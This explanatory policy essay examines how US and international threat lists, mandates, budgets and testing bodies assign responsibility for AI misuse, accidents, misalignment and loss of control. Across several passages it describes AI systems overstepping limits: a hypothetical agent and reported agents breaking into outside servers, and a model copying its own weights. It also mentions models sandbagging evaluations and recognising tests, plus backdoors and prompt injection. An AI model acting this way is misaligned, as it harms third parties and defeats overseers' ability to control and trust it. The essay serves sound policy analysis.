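# How government lists of AI threats decide who is responsible for misalignment

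## Misuse, accident and loss of control, and how a list of threats names an owner

Governments usually start addressing the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) by writing them down. A threat list is the passage in a law, executive order, national strategy or agency mandate that names these dangers. It may be only a sentence long, but officials rely on it when they decide which agency acts, what that agency may spend, what it tests, and who is told when something goes wrong.

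Government lists of AI threats include both things people do with AI, like designing a weapon or defrauding a bank, and things AI systems do without anybody wanting them to. Governments have put these unwanted failures in the same category as deliberate attacks, given them a category of their own, or left them out. This choice may decide whether any public body has the job of dealing with AI systems that escape human control.

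### The basic terms

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. For example, scammers clone an executive's voice to trick a company into making a bank transfer. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, documents this kind of scam.

An unintended failure, or accident, is harm from an AI system that no developer, user or attacker intended. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes how Arkansas introduced an algorithm to set the hours of home care for people with disabilities. The software mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and got the calculation wrong for more than 19% of the people in the programme. Neither the agency nor the vendor noticed the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

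Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not want. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent was misaligned, but nobody was harmed, so there was no accident. Accidents can also happen without misalignment, as in Arkansas, where the cause was a faulty calculation.

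Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment is one possible cause. In a laboratory study, researchers showed a model what they presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the model copied them to new servers. A system that did this outside the laboratory and kept running after its operators tried to shut it down would be out of control.

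Misuse and accident describe what people intended, misalignment describes how a system behaves, and loss of control describes the situation people end up in. Loss of control can therefore be intended or unintended. For example, someone could build or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe AI systems should be free of it.

The hard case involves an AI agent, a system that carries out a string of actions on a computer by itself. Its developer tells it to win a test. The agent finds that the answers are on another company's server, breaks in and copies them, though nobody told it to touch that server. A person who did this would be a criminal. Bengio made the same comparison in September 2026 in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, where he said that real agents had taken actions that "would be crimes if committed by a human".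 But no human intended the break-in in this case. By the definitions above, it is an unintended failure and a case of misalignment. Whether the developer also lost control depends on whether anyone could have stopped the agent in time.

In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models, and how to classify the incident is still in dispute. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the intrusion "primarily as a security issue" and later as the work of misaligned models. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, found both neglected cybersecurity and a deeper fault in how companies train agents. Tucker, Dignum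 and Ericson (2026) replied in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel had misrepresented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. Under each reading, the case would go to a different body: a cybersecurity agency, an AI testing centre, or a court that enforces company liability.

### Ways of sorting AI harm

By 2019 most people who wrote about AI risk divided it into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) found this division useful but too narrow, because it directs attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. They added a third perspective, structure, which covers how a technology changes the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions. For example, if AI made missile submarines easier to track,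 a nuclear power might fear losing its ability to strike back and so escalate first in a crisis, even though no AI system had failed and no one had misused one.

Ordinary accidents can also have structural causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators blamed brittle vision software. Investigators later established that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. An agency that classifies this crash as an "accident" and asks only for better sensors will miss most of its causes.

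Hoffmann, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), started from recorded cases instead. She closely read over 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit archive of more than 1,200, and identified six mechanisms of harm. She then checked these against a random sample of 200 incidents.

| Mechanism | Who intends the harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
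| Harm by design | The developer, usually with the user | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
| Misuse | The user, against the developer's intentions | State-backed hackers who used ChatGPT for phishing |
| Attack on an AI system | An attacker | Prompts that get a chatbot past its safeguards |
| AI failure | Nobody | Wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition |
| Failure of human oversight | Nobody | Reviewers who went along with a voice-matching tool that flagged 97% of recorded English tests |
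| Integration harm | Nobody | A Starbucks scheduling tool that did its job and left staff with erratic hours |

AI failure was the most common mechanism, appearing in 89 of the 200 sampled incidents (an incident can involve more than one mechanism). The database depends on press reports, so it reflects what journalists choose to cover. The failures Hoffmann describes are biased risk scores, wrongful arrests and car crashes, which are very different from a system nobody can stop. Still, a threat list that covers only misuse leaves out a large share of the recorded harm.

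The sample also shows how hard it is to determine intent. In 48 of the incidents there was too little information to tell whether someone had misused an existing model or built one for the purpose. Negligence and reckless disregard of easily foreseeable harm fall between accident and malice. When the evidence was inconclusive, Hoffmann treated borderline harm as unintentional, which skews the totals somewhat toward unintentional harm. On this account, incidents are worth sorting because a remedy for one kind may not work for another. Security practices help against misuse and attacks but not when a tool works perfectly in the wrong setting, and better testing reduces AI failures but doesn't make human supervisors more attentive.

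The *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition came out in February 2026, defines only its first category of risk by intent. That category, malicious use, covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. The second, malfunctions, groups loss of control with reliability problems such as invented legal citations and buggy code. The third, systemic risks, covers the effects of wide deployment across society on jobs and human autonomy.

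The report cautions that its categories are not "exhaustive or mutually exclusive", and its contents bear this out. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page to hijack an agent that reads it. This is a deliberate attack, but the report discusses it in a box in the chapter on reliability. The malfunctions category also includes the person who orders an AI system to undermine human control. Labels also differ between documents. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI counts loss of control itself as a systemic risk.

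Governments have agreed on wording that covers both misuse and loss of control. In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The declaration covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, and warns of "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It describes the possible harm as "either deliberate or unintentional".

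The Bletchley Declaration also left each country free to classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. The governments expressed special concern about both dangers in cybersecurity and biotechnology, where security agencies already have people and money. A country could therefore accept the declaration in full and still treat uncontrolled AI as a cyber defence matter.

### How much control, and for how long

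Two governments that both list loss of control may mean different things by it. The *International AI Safety Report* reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The definition used by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI requires only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. If engineers struggled for a weekend with an intrusion by an autonomous system before shutting it down, the incident could meet the panel's definition but would fall well short of the report's.

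Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found the same disagreement across the literature, along with others, such as whether an AI system must first become more intelligent than people. They proposed a scale in place of a single definition. From 130 works they extracted 12 concrete scenarios and placed each by its severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and its persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). The scenarios fell into three degrees:

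- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, but stays below the level of economic damage at which the US Department of Homeland Security and other federal bodies count an event as a national one.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible. Human extinction is the case they have in mind.

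The scale is rough. Economic damage stands in for both severity and persistence, the axes run from 0 to 100 in arbitrary units, and Stix and colleagues do not regard the boundaries as exact. It is also unclear where the scale would place a catastrophe that killed most but not all of humanity. The scale still helps in reading government documents, because different degrees call for different owners. A company and its regulator can handle a deviation, but a bounded loss of control needs whoever manages national emergencies. Apollo Research's summary of the work, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), warns that confusing the degrees invites overreaction to small failures and too little preparation for large ones.

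Stix and colleagues also separate two triggers, misalignment and what they call a pure malfunction, which is a breakdown with no unwanted aim behind it. They expect such breakdowns to continue even if researchers solved alignment. An agency with a mandate for misalignment alone would therefore be responsible for only part of the risk.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make a more basic complaint in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, that writers on the subject rarely explain what control is. The paper defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose some control, at some level, to AI far weaker than the superintelligent machines of the usual scenarios, and could have done so long ago. This is a fair correction to the picture of a single dramatic takeover, but a reporting law that used the same definition would probably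 cover any technology that upsets people's plans.

Loss of control has quickly come to look less remote. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for severe loss of control, which would require sufficient capability, a tendency to use it harmfully and a setting that gave the system the opportunity. By September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had concluded that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had occurred together in a real system that summer. The panel did not predict a severe case, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

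### From category to owner

A risk has an owner when a document makes a public body responsible for it and gives that body a duty, a power or a budget. A category on a threat list can lead to an owner through four steps, each of which can fail.

An agency becomes responsible for a listed threat when drafters write the list into a mandate. A speech or declaration binds no agency, but a statute that orders an agency to evaluate certain risks makes its head accountable for that work. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, as Stix and colleagues describe it, includes loss-of-control scenarios among the incidents whose likelihood the Department of Energy would have to evaluate. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments named unintended control problems but gave no national agency a duty to deal with them. They instead placed a "particularly strong responsibility" on the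 developers of frontier systems.

Next, agency heads ask for funds to do what the mandate lists, and they hire people who know about it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already noticed that the choice of experts depends heavily on the category of threat. People concerned with misuse looked to biotechnology and other fields whose results can be used for good or harm, while people concerned with accidents looked to machine learning scientists and engineers. An office staffed by virologists and cyber analysts will tend to find biological and cyber threats. This step fails when a legislature assigns a duty without funding it. It can also fail less visibly, when a single budget covers deliberate and accidental harm and the money goes to the more familiar of the two.

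The staff then build tests for whatever is on the list. In Hoffmann's account, evaluators assess misuse by checking whether a model can perform a given malicious task, how well it does so, and how much it adds to the means people already have. These checks measure what a model will do when asked, whereas a test for misalignment has to detect what it does without being asked. In one example from the *International AI Safety Report*, evaluators tell a model that a high score on an exam about dangerous capabilities may lead to the removal of those capabilities, then look for signs that it holds back. Such results are hard to trust because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so an agency with a mandate and funding can still lack a useful measurement of misalignment.

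The two sorts of test overlap. A test of how well a model breaks into computers is equally relevant to the hacker who might use it and to the agent in the hard case, which broke in by itself. An agency with no mandate for accidents may therefore know a lot about them.

In the last step, incident reports tend to go to the body whose category seems to match. A company that discovers an intruder in its systems calls the police or a cybersecurity agency, which naturally asks who the attacker was. If the intruder was an AI agent that someone was testing, the report may stay with investigators who have no reason to study how developers train models, and never reach the people who do. This can distort the lists themselves, because officials revise them partly based on the reports they receive, and a danger looks rare to them if its reports go to the wrong body.

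### Three kinds of list and five questions

A grouped list places unintended failure under misuse or under security threats. A separate list gives it a category of its own, as the *International AI Safety Report* does with malfunctions. A silent list does not mention it. The kind of list is only the start of the chain, so comparing documents takes five questions:

1. Category: where does the document place unintended failure?
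2. Responsible body: which agency, if any, has a duty or a power to deal with it?
3. Money: what funding follows?
4. Measurement: what do officials test or count?
5. Incident reporting: who has to tell whom when something goes wrong?

One concern is that lists that group loss of control with other AI threats leave no agency responsible for it. If so, agencies that use grouped lists should have no duty, money, test or reporting channel for failures nobody intended, while agencies that use separate lists should have at least some of these. An agency that uses a grouped list but funds misalignment research and tests for misalignment would be evidence against the claim. A list that names loss of control separately but has no agency responsible for it would also be evidence against the claim, because something other than grouping would have to explain the gap. Even if both were found, grouping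 might still do harm by assigning the risk to an ill-suited agency, such as a cybersecurity agency that could close a case once it had removed the intruder.

Comparisons between countries can mislead. A government that already worries about loss of control is more likely both to give it a separate category and to fund work on it, so the two can go together even if the category makes no difference. Better evidence comes from a single body whose list changed while most of its staff and budget stayed the same, but there are few such cases.

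## The Biden documents of 2023 and 2024: evading human control on a list of weapons risks

In October 2023, days before governments endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which put the evasion of human control on the same list as weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Over the next fifteen months, federal agencies turned the order into tests, guidelines and risk assessments. These documents are easier to compare than documents from different countries because a single administration wrote them all, yet they place unintended failure in different categories.

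Most of these measures are no longer in force. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI lasted until June 2026, when Trump replaced it with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House called the old memorandum outdated and complained of its "ideological mandates". Federal guidelines on the misuse of AI models had reached only a second draft when Trump revoked the order, and they were not binding. A 2021 statute, which doesn't depend on either document, requires the agencies that look after critical infrastructure to assess the risks to it.

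### A threat list inside a definition

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) includes the order's list in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". This is a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at tasks that seriously endanger security, the economy or public health, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The definition gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons; powering cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

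A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards. Paul Scharre explained in a 2023 commentary for his think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), that companies often train their models to refuse dangerous tasks, but further training that costs a few hundred dollars can remove the refusals.

The third example leaves open who does the evading. Someone might use a model to write false reports for an inspector, which would be misuse. Or the model itself might deceive the people who supervise it, which would be misalignment and need not involve any ill will. The wording covers both. The list groups this example with two others that describe what a model lets people do to other people, and so places loss of control among threats to national security.

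### Which agency got which task

In section 4 of the order, on safety and security, Biden handed out the work. These were the main tasks that matched the three examples:

| Danger in the definition | Task | Deadline | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Homeland Security evaluates how AI could help people make them | 180 days | The president |
| CBRN weapons | Energy plans tools and facilities for testing models | 270 days | Nobody named |
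| CBRN weapons | Defense commissions a study of AI and biosecurity | 120 days | The defense secretary and four other officials |
| Cyberattack | Commerce proposes rules that make US cloud firms report foreign customers who train large models | 90 days | Commerce |
| Cyberattack | Defense and Homeland Security try out AI tools that find flaws in government software | 180 days | The national security adviser |
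| Evasion of human control | None | None | Nobody |

The Commerce Department came closest to being responsible for the item on evading human control. Under the Defense Production Act, a law on supplies for national defence, Commerce had to make companies hand over the results of their red-team tests, in which testers provoke or attack a system to find its flaws. Until Commerce set other criteria, this applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order's definition of red-teaming covered both misuse and "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", which is a fair description of unintended failure.

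Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency within Commerce, had written guidelines for such tests, companies also had to report on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence events, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". Self-replication is a standard loss-of-control scenario, so Commerce could expect some evidence about that danger, but a company had to report such a test only if it had chosen to run one. The subjects did not include deception or obfuscation, the two means of evading control that the definition names. The requirement was also temporary, so later reporting would depend heavily on NIST's guidelines.

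### Guidelines that left accidents out

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, a new testing centre inside NIST that has since changed its name and mandate, was assigned to write the red-teaming guidelines. Its first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), appeared in July 2024. The institute cited Biden's request for the guidelines as its authority but covered only the risk that people deliberately misuse a model to cause harm.

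The draft's examples of misuse are CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, sexual images of children or of adults who haven't consented, and models that "aid deception and obfuscation", a phrase that clearly echoes the order. But the order described models that might permit the evasion of human control, with or without a human culprit, whereas "aid" implies that the model is helping somebody to deceive.

The institute excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination in the main text and referred developers to NIST's general framework for managing AI risk. It mentioned excluding "accidental AI harms to public safety" only in an endnote.

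The method also assumes an attacker. A developer first writes threat profiles, each naming a threat actor, the malicious task that actor wants to carry out, and the capabilities the task requires. The developer then estimates how often such people might attempt the task, measures the model's capabilities, and has a red team play the attacker. An agent that breaks into a server unasked has no threat actor behind it, so the developer would have no profile to write. Tests based on the profile of a human hacker would measure how well the agent can break into a server, but not how likely it is to do so unasked.

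NIST released the second draft of the institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order, and took comments until mid-March (NIST, 2025). The draft no longer included "deception and obfuscation" among its examples of misuse. It repeated the order's wording about evading human control only as part of the official definition, in a footnote and the glossary. The institute moved the exclusion of accidents from the endnotes to a footnote on the page that sets out the scope, where readers were more likely to see it.

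Most of the other changes added detail about misuse. The second draft has an appendix on chemical and biological misuse and another on cyber misuse, but none on evading human control. It describes what eight groups can do, from cloud providers to the general public. It concentrates on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do without it. The first draft advised developers to set a threshold of unacceptable risk for each threat profile, while the second advises them to match safeguards to the capabilities they expect.

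A guide can reasonably cover only misuse if another guide covers accidents. But the order required companies to report on self-replication only until NIST's red-teaming guidelines existed. If NIST had completed AI 800-1 and treated it as those guidelines, the order's only specific reporting requirement on loss of control could have lapsed, replaced by a document that excludes accidents.

### Testing for autonomy under the 2024 memorandum

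The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 2024) came closer to identifying who is responsible. It traced the risks of AI to both "deliberate misuse and accidents" and accepted that harm could occur "even without malicious intent". Scharre, in another commentary for CNAS (2024), called this acknowledgement significant in a document largely about falling behind competitors and speeding up the government's own use of AI.

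Biden divided the testing of advanced models among three bodies. The AI Safety Institute was to lead voluntary, unclassified tests before release, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, "system autonomy" and other risks. The National Security Agency, the electronic intelligence service, had 120 days to develop classified tests of how far AI systems could speed up cyberattacks "if misused". The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, was to test for nuclear and radiological risks. It had to complete its first evaluations within 180 days and report to the president every year. Other agencies that tested AI systems had to share their results with the institute within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules.

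The memorandum therefore made the institute responsible for autonomy, but it describes autonomy in two ways. The passage on the institute's permanent role uses the term "system autonomy", which doesn't imply intent. For its first tests, which had to cover at least two models within 180 days, the institute had to assess whether models could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and whether they could automate the development of other models with dangerous capabilities.

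"Malicious" is an odd word for a system that nobody intends to do harm. An evaluator could apply it to the act, so that a break-in counts whatever the reason for it. But the more natural test would be to give a model a harmful task and see how much of it the model can complete without help, which would again miss what the model does unasked. The institute was free to add "other risks", so it could test for misalignment but didn't have to.

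The instructions on what the institute should publish also emphasize misuse. Of the five topics for its guidance to developers, three concern weapons and cyberattacks, harassment and impersonation, and "malicious or improper use". The other two, on testing safeguards and managing risk in general, could apply to accidents but don't mention them. The institute was the government's channel for warning a developer about a dangerous model, but only after a finding that the model's capabilities "could be used" to do serious harm to the public.

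Even so, the institute counts as an owner here, because it had a duty to test for autonomy, a deadline, and an annual report to make to the president. But it lacked the power to compel testing, so the tests were voluntary and the first round depended on the companies' cooperation. The first annual report was due in July 2025, six months into a new administration.

### Failures of design as a separate category

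The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), working under the same executive order, sorted the dangers differently. In December 2023, its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) divided AI risks to infrastructure such as power grids and water supplies into three categories: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. DHS (2024) kept three categories in its guidelines for infrastructure operators, announced on 29 April 2024. The guidelines met a deadline in Biden's order, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

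The third category in DHS's *Mitigating AI Risk* guidelines covers malfunctions and "unintended behavior harmful to critical infrastructure", whether the fault lies in planning, structure, implementation or execution. The guidelines also adopt a NIST definition of safety that includes reducing "the possibility of unexpected harms". This is a fully separate list because it requires neither an attacker nor a malicious act.

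The separate category had a basis in the order itself. Section 4 told the agencies responsible for infrastructure to examine how AI might expose their sectors to "critical failures, physical attacks, and cyber attacks". This gave a whole set of agencies responsibility for accidents, although another part of the order had left loss of control without an agency. The lead agency for each sector had to send Homeland Security an assessment within 90 days and then every year. White House officials were also to work on making the resulting safety guidelines compulsory within 240 days of their completion. If the April release counts as completion, that deadline fell on 25 December 2024, less than four weeks before the order ended.

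The category covers AI that harms infrastructure, typically a tool that an operator has installed, such as software that balances a power grid. A frontier model that escaped its developer's control would fall under it only if it damaged a grid, a pipeline or something similar.

### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the first round of assessments. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers 17 of them, which nine agencies wrote for 16 sectors and one subsector. The auditors checked each one for six activities, from explaining its method to matching remedies with risks.

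The agencies described risks better than they measured them. All 17 assessments identified uses of AI in the sector, 15 fully documented their method, and 16 fully identified ways to reduce risk. Only one estimated how likely any harm was. None fully evaluated the level of risk, which depends on both the likelihood and the size of the impact, so none could fully match its remedies to its risks. Officials said they had only had 90 days. GAO also blamed Homeland Security's instructions, which hadn't fully covered the six activities. A revised template in August 2024 filled some gaps but still didn't fully cover likelihood.

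GAO scored whole assessments and, because the contents were sensitive, did not say which agency had done what. Readers therefore can't tell from the scores whether agencies took design failures as seriously as attacks. GAO's public summary page is a small sign of how easily accidents get overlooked. It described the problem as a failure to measure how much harm "an attack" could cause and the probability of "attacks", and left out the reviewed scheme's category for failures without an attacker.

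Homeland Security accepted GAO's recommendation to improve its guidance but has not yet carried it out. In March 2025 Trump ordered a review of infrastructure policy, which paused the work. As of February 2026, the department expected to finish in March 2027.

### The five questions

| Question | Executive order | 2024 memorandum | NIST AI 800-1 | Infrastructure guidelines and assessments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
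| Category | Grouped with weapons and cyberattack | Names accidents, but groups autonomy with weapons and cyber tests | Excludes accidents | Separate: failures of design |
| Responsible body | None for control; Commerce collects company test results | AI Safety Institute | Developers, voluntarily | The lead agency for each sector, reporting to Homeland Security |
| Money | No sum for control | Research priority for eight agencies, no sum | None | No sum in the order |
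| Measurement | Company red-team results | Capability tests of at least two models | Capabilities that help an attacker | Sector assessments, none with a full level of risk |
| Incident reporting | Test results only | Test results only | Misuse, to incident databases and other developers | An advisory board to suggest improvements to incident response |

Funding was the weakest part of the Biden documents, partly because a president can't appropriate money. The Energy Department's testing tools depended on "available appropriations". In the memorandum, Biden told eight agencies, including Defense, Energy and the National Science Foundation, to prioritize research on AI safety and trustworthiness. This could include interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, which is relevant to misalignment. But he attached no budget to the instruction and put none of the eight in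 charge.

Incident reporting hardly existed. Companies had to give the Commerce Department their test results, but the order's section on safety and security did not require anyone to report accidents. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advised developers to report incidents publicly, but it defined those incidents as cases of misuse.

The executive order is the best evidence so far for the claim that grouping loss of control with other risks leaves no one responsible for it. Its definition listed three dangers, but only the two with human culprits received tasks and deadlines. The memorandum is evidence against the claim. It also listed autonomy among weapons and cyber risks, but assigned it to a named body with a deadline and a report. Both documents can be explained more simply by which government bodies existed at the time. In October 2023 the government had departments for weapons and for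 cyber defence but none for AI systems that deceive their supervisors. A year later the AI Safety Institute existed and could be assigned the problem. The infrastructure guidelines show that giving a risk its own category can make someone responsible for it without producing any useful measurement.

Trump's replacement memorandum of June 2026 is clearer about accidents in one respect, because it defines the response to AI incidents as covering "intentional or unintentional" loss of performance, from technical malfunctions to attacks. It also tells agencies to prioritise research on controllability, subject to funding. These provisions apply to the systems that the military, the intelligence services and other national security agencies use themselves. The published text does not renew the division of labour for testing commercial models before release, and Trump did not address the memorandum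 to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department houses the testing centre.

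## The federal AI testing centre since 2025: a mandate for demonstrable risks

The U.S. AI Safety Institute outlasted the documents that set its tasks. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It stayed inside NIST and kept testing frontier models through both changes. But its threat list changed, so it is one of the few bodies that have worked with two successive lists.

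### Two changes of name

Lutnick presented the first change as a break with the past, complaining of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". But FedScoop, a news site on government technology, judged that the centre's main role would stay "more or less the same". In late May, Lutnick had told an awards ceremony that people wanted somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?" and had promised not to regulate, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

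The second change came after Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), on 29 September. The order directs agencies to call AI "super intelligence" (SI). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. NIST probably renamed the centre to comply. It last changed its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017), on 30 September, and the centre was using its new name when it issued guidance on incidents in October.

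### The mandates compared

In his memorandum of October 2024, Biden told the institute to test for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, "system autonomy" and other areas. The current mandate, published on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, tells the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This list keeps the first three items in the same order but omits autonomy.

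| | Memorandum of October 2024 | Current mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers to test for | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, autonomy, others | "Demonstrable" risks, with cyber, biological and chemical ones as examples |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Deadline | At least two models within 180 days | None |
| Report | To the president, every year | None |
| Advice to developers | Misuse, safeguards, risk management in general | Measuring and improving security |
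| Foreign systems | No specific task among the testing duties | Compare them with US systems and look for backdoors |

NIST does not define "demonstrable". The word most naturally means that testers can show the risk in a working model, which favours testing for capabilities. Testers can show that a model writes working attack code by having it write some. A tendency to deceive its supervisors is harder to show, since models can often recognise a test. Still, the word doesn't rule out misalignment, because the laboratory study in which a model copied itself to new servers was also a demonstration, and "such as" leaves the list of risks open. The centre may therefore test for misalignment, though it has no instruction to do so.

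The mandate mentions deception once, where it requires the centre to assess adversaries' systems for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". A backdoor is a hidden feature that makes software act differently on a secret signal. Somebody has to plant it, so this duty concerns attacks. An American model that misled its own developers might look much the same from outside, but the mandate does not require the centre to check for that.

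The loss of autonomy seems to date from the first change of name. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, dates the turn towards national security and foreign developments to Lutnick's announcement of June 2025. The second change altered little beyond the vocabulary. NIST has kept the opening sentence it showed its advisory committee that June (NIST, 2025), with "SI" in place of "AI". In the version that ETCentric reprinted, Lutnick had separate lines on resisting foreign regulation and on working with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory towards US dominance of international standards. NIST has since merged the two lines and replaced the laboratory's name with "NIST staff".

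### The AI Action Plan and its money

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which recommends over 90 actions, more than 25 of which name NIST, according to slides by NIST (2026). Most of the dangers these actions address are things that people do. NIST is to maintain evaluations related to national security, check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, consider a standard for detecting deepfakes in legal evidence, and help secure data centres. It is also to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its general framework for managing AI risk. The institute had referred developers to that framework for dangers its misuse guidelines did not cover.

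The plan nevertheless supports work directly relevant to unintended failure. IFP found that the centre's tasks included research on interpretability, control (methods of keeping an AI system within limits even if it is misaligned) and robustness against attack, as well as building incident response into industry standards. IFP classed the research under bringing expertise into government, separately from the risks that the centre should evaluate. The plan recommends these actions but doesn't require any agency to carry them out.

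To trace the money, IFP estimated what the centre's tasks would cost and compared the result with what it receives.

| Annual sum | What it is | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About $15 million | Actual funding, fiscal year 2026 | $10 million from Congress, plus part of a $10 million loan spread over two years |
| $27 million | The president's request for 2027 | An $11 million base, and $16 million for rapid tests, Chinese models and tracking AI progress |
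| $26 million | IFP's "limited" centre | Basic evaluations and standards |
| $84 million | IFP's "equipped" centre | All the tasks in the plan |

IFP's "limited" centre would have no capacity to work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and could not add AI incidents to industry standards. The tasks closest to loss of control are thus among the first to be cut when money is short, and the centre's actual funding is well below even this version. The 2027 request adds $16 million but states no share for control research. The loan came from a fund for modernising government technology, and its terms, which predate the plan, emphasise testing models for dual-use capabilities. IFP wants a bigger centre, so its estimates may be high, but the published purposes of the existing money also suggest that work on loss of control is a low priority.

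The centre is also much smaller than its British counterpart. In July 2026, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis by the AI policy publication Transformer, reported that the UK institute had almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News in November, gave a ratio of eight to one, apparently because it left out the loan.

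Turnover among the centre's directors has been high. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, Transformer reported. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has since been acting director. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Commerce officials then expected to name a new director in the coming weeks. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political pressure on the centre's findings, while others thought the move might bring it more money.

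### The order of June 2026

By spring 2026, hacking was at the top of the government's list of dangers. Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could carry out large cyberattacks with little human help. IFP describes a hurried response in which the White House set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. CISA, the agency that defends critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

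On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He had withdrawn an earlier version over fears for US competitiveness, according to a summary for clients, Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The final text divides the work among security and finance agencies:

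- The Treasury forms a clearinghouse, with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, that finds and checks software flaws and coordinates the repairs. Companies take part voluntarily.
- CISA issues binding directives on the defence of civilian federal systems. It also helps bodies such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools.
- The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
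- The director of the NSA decides which models qualify.

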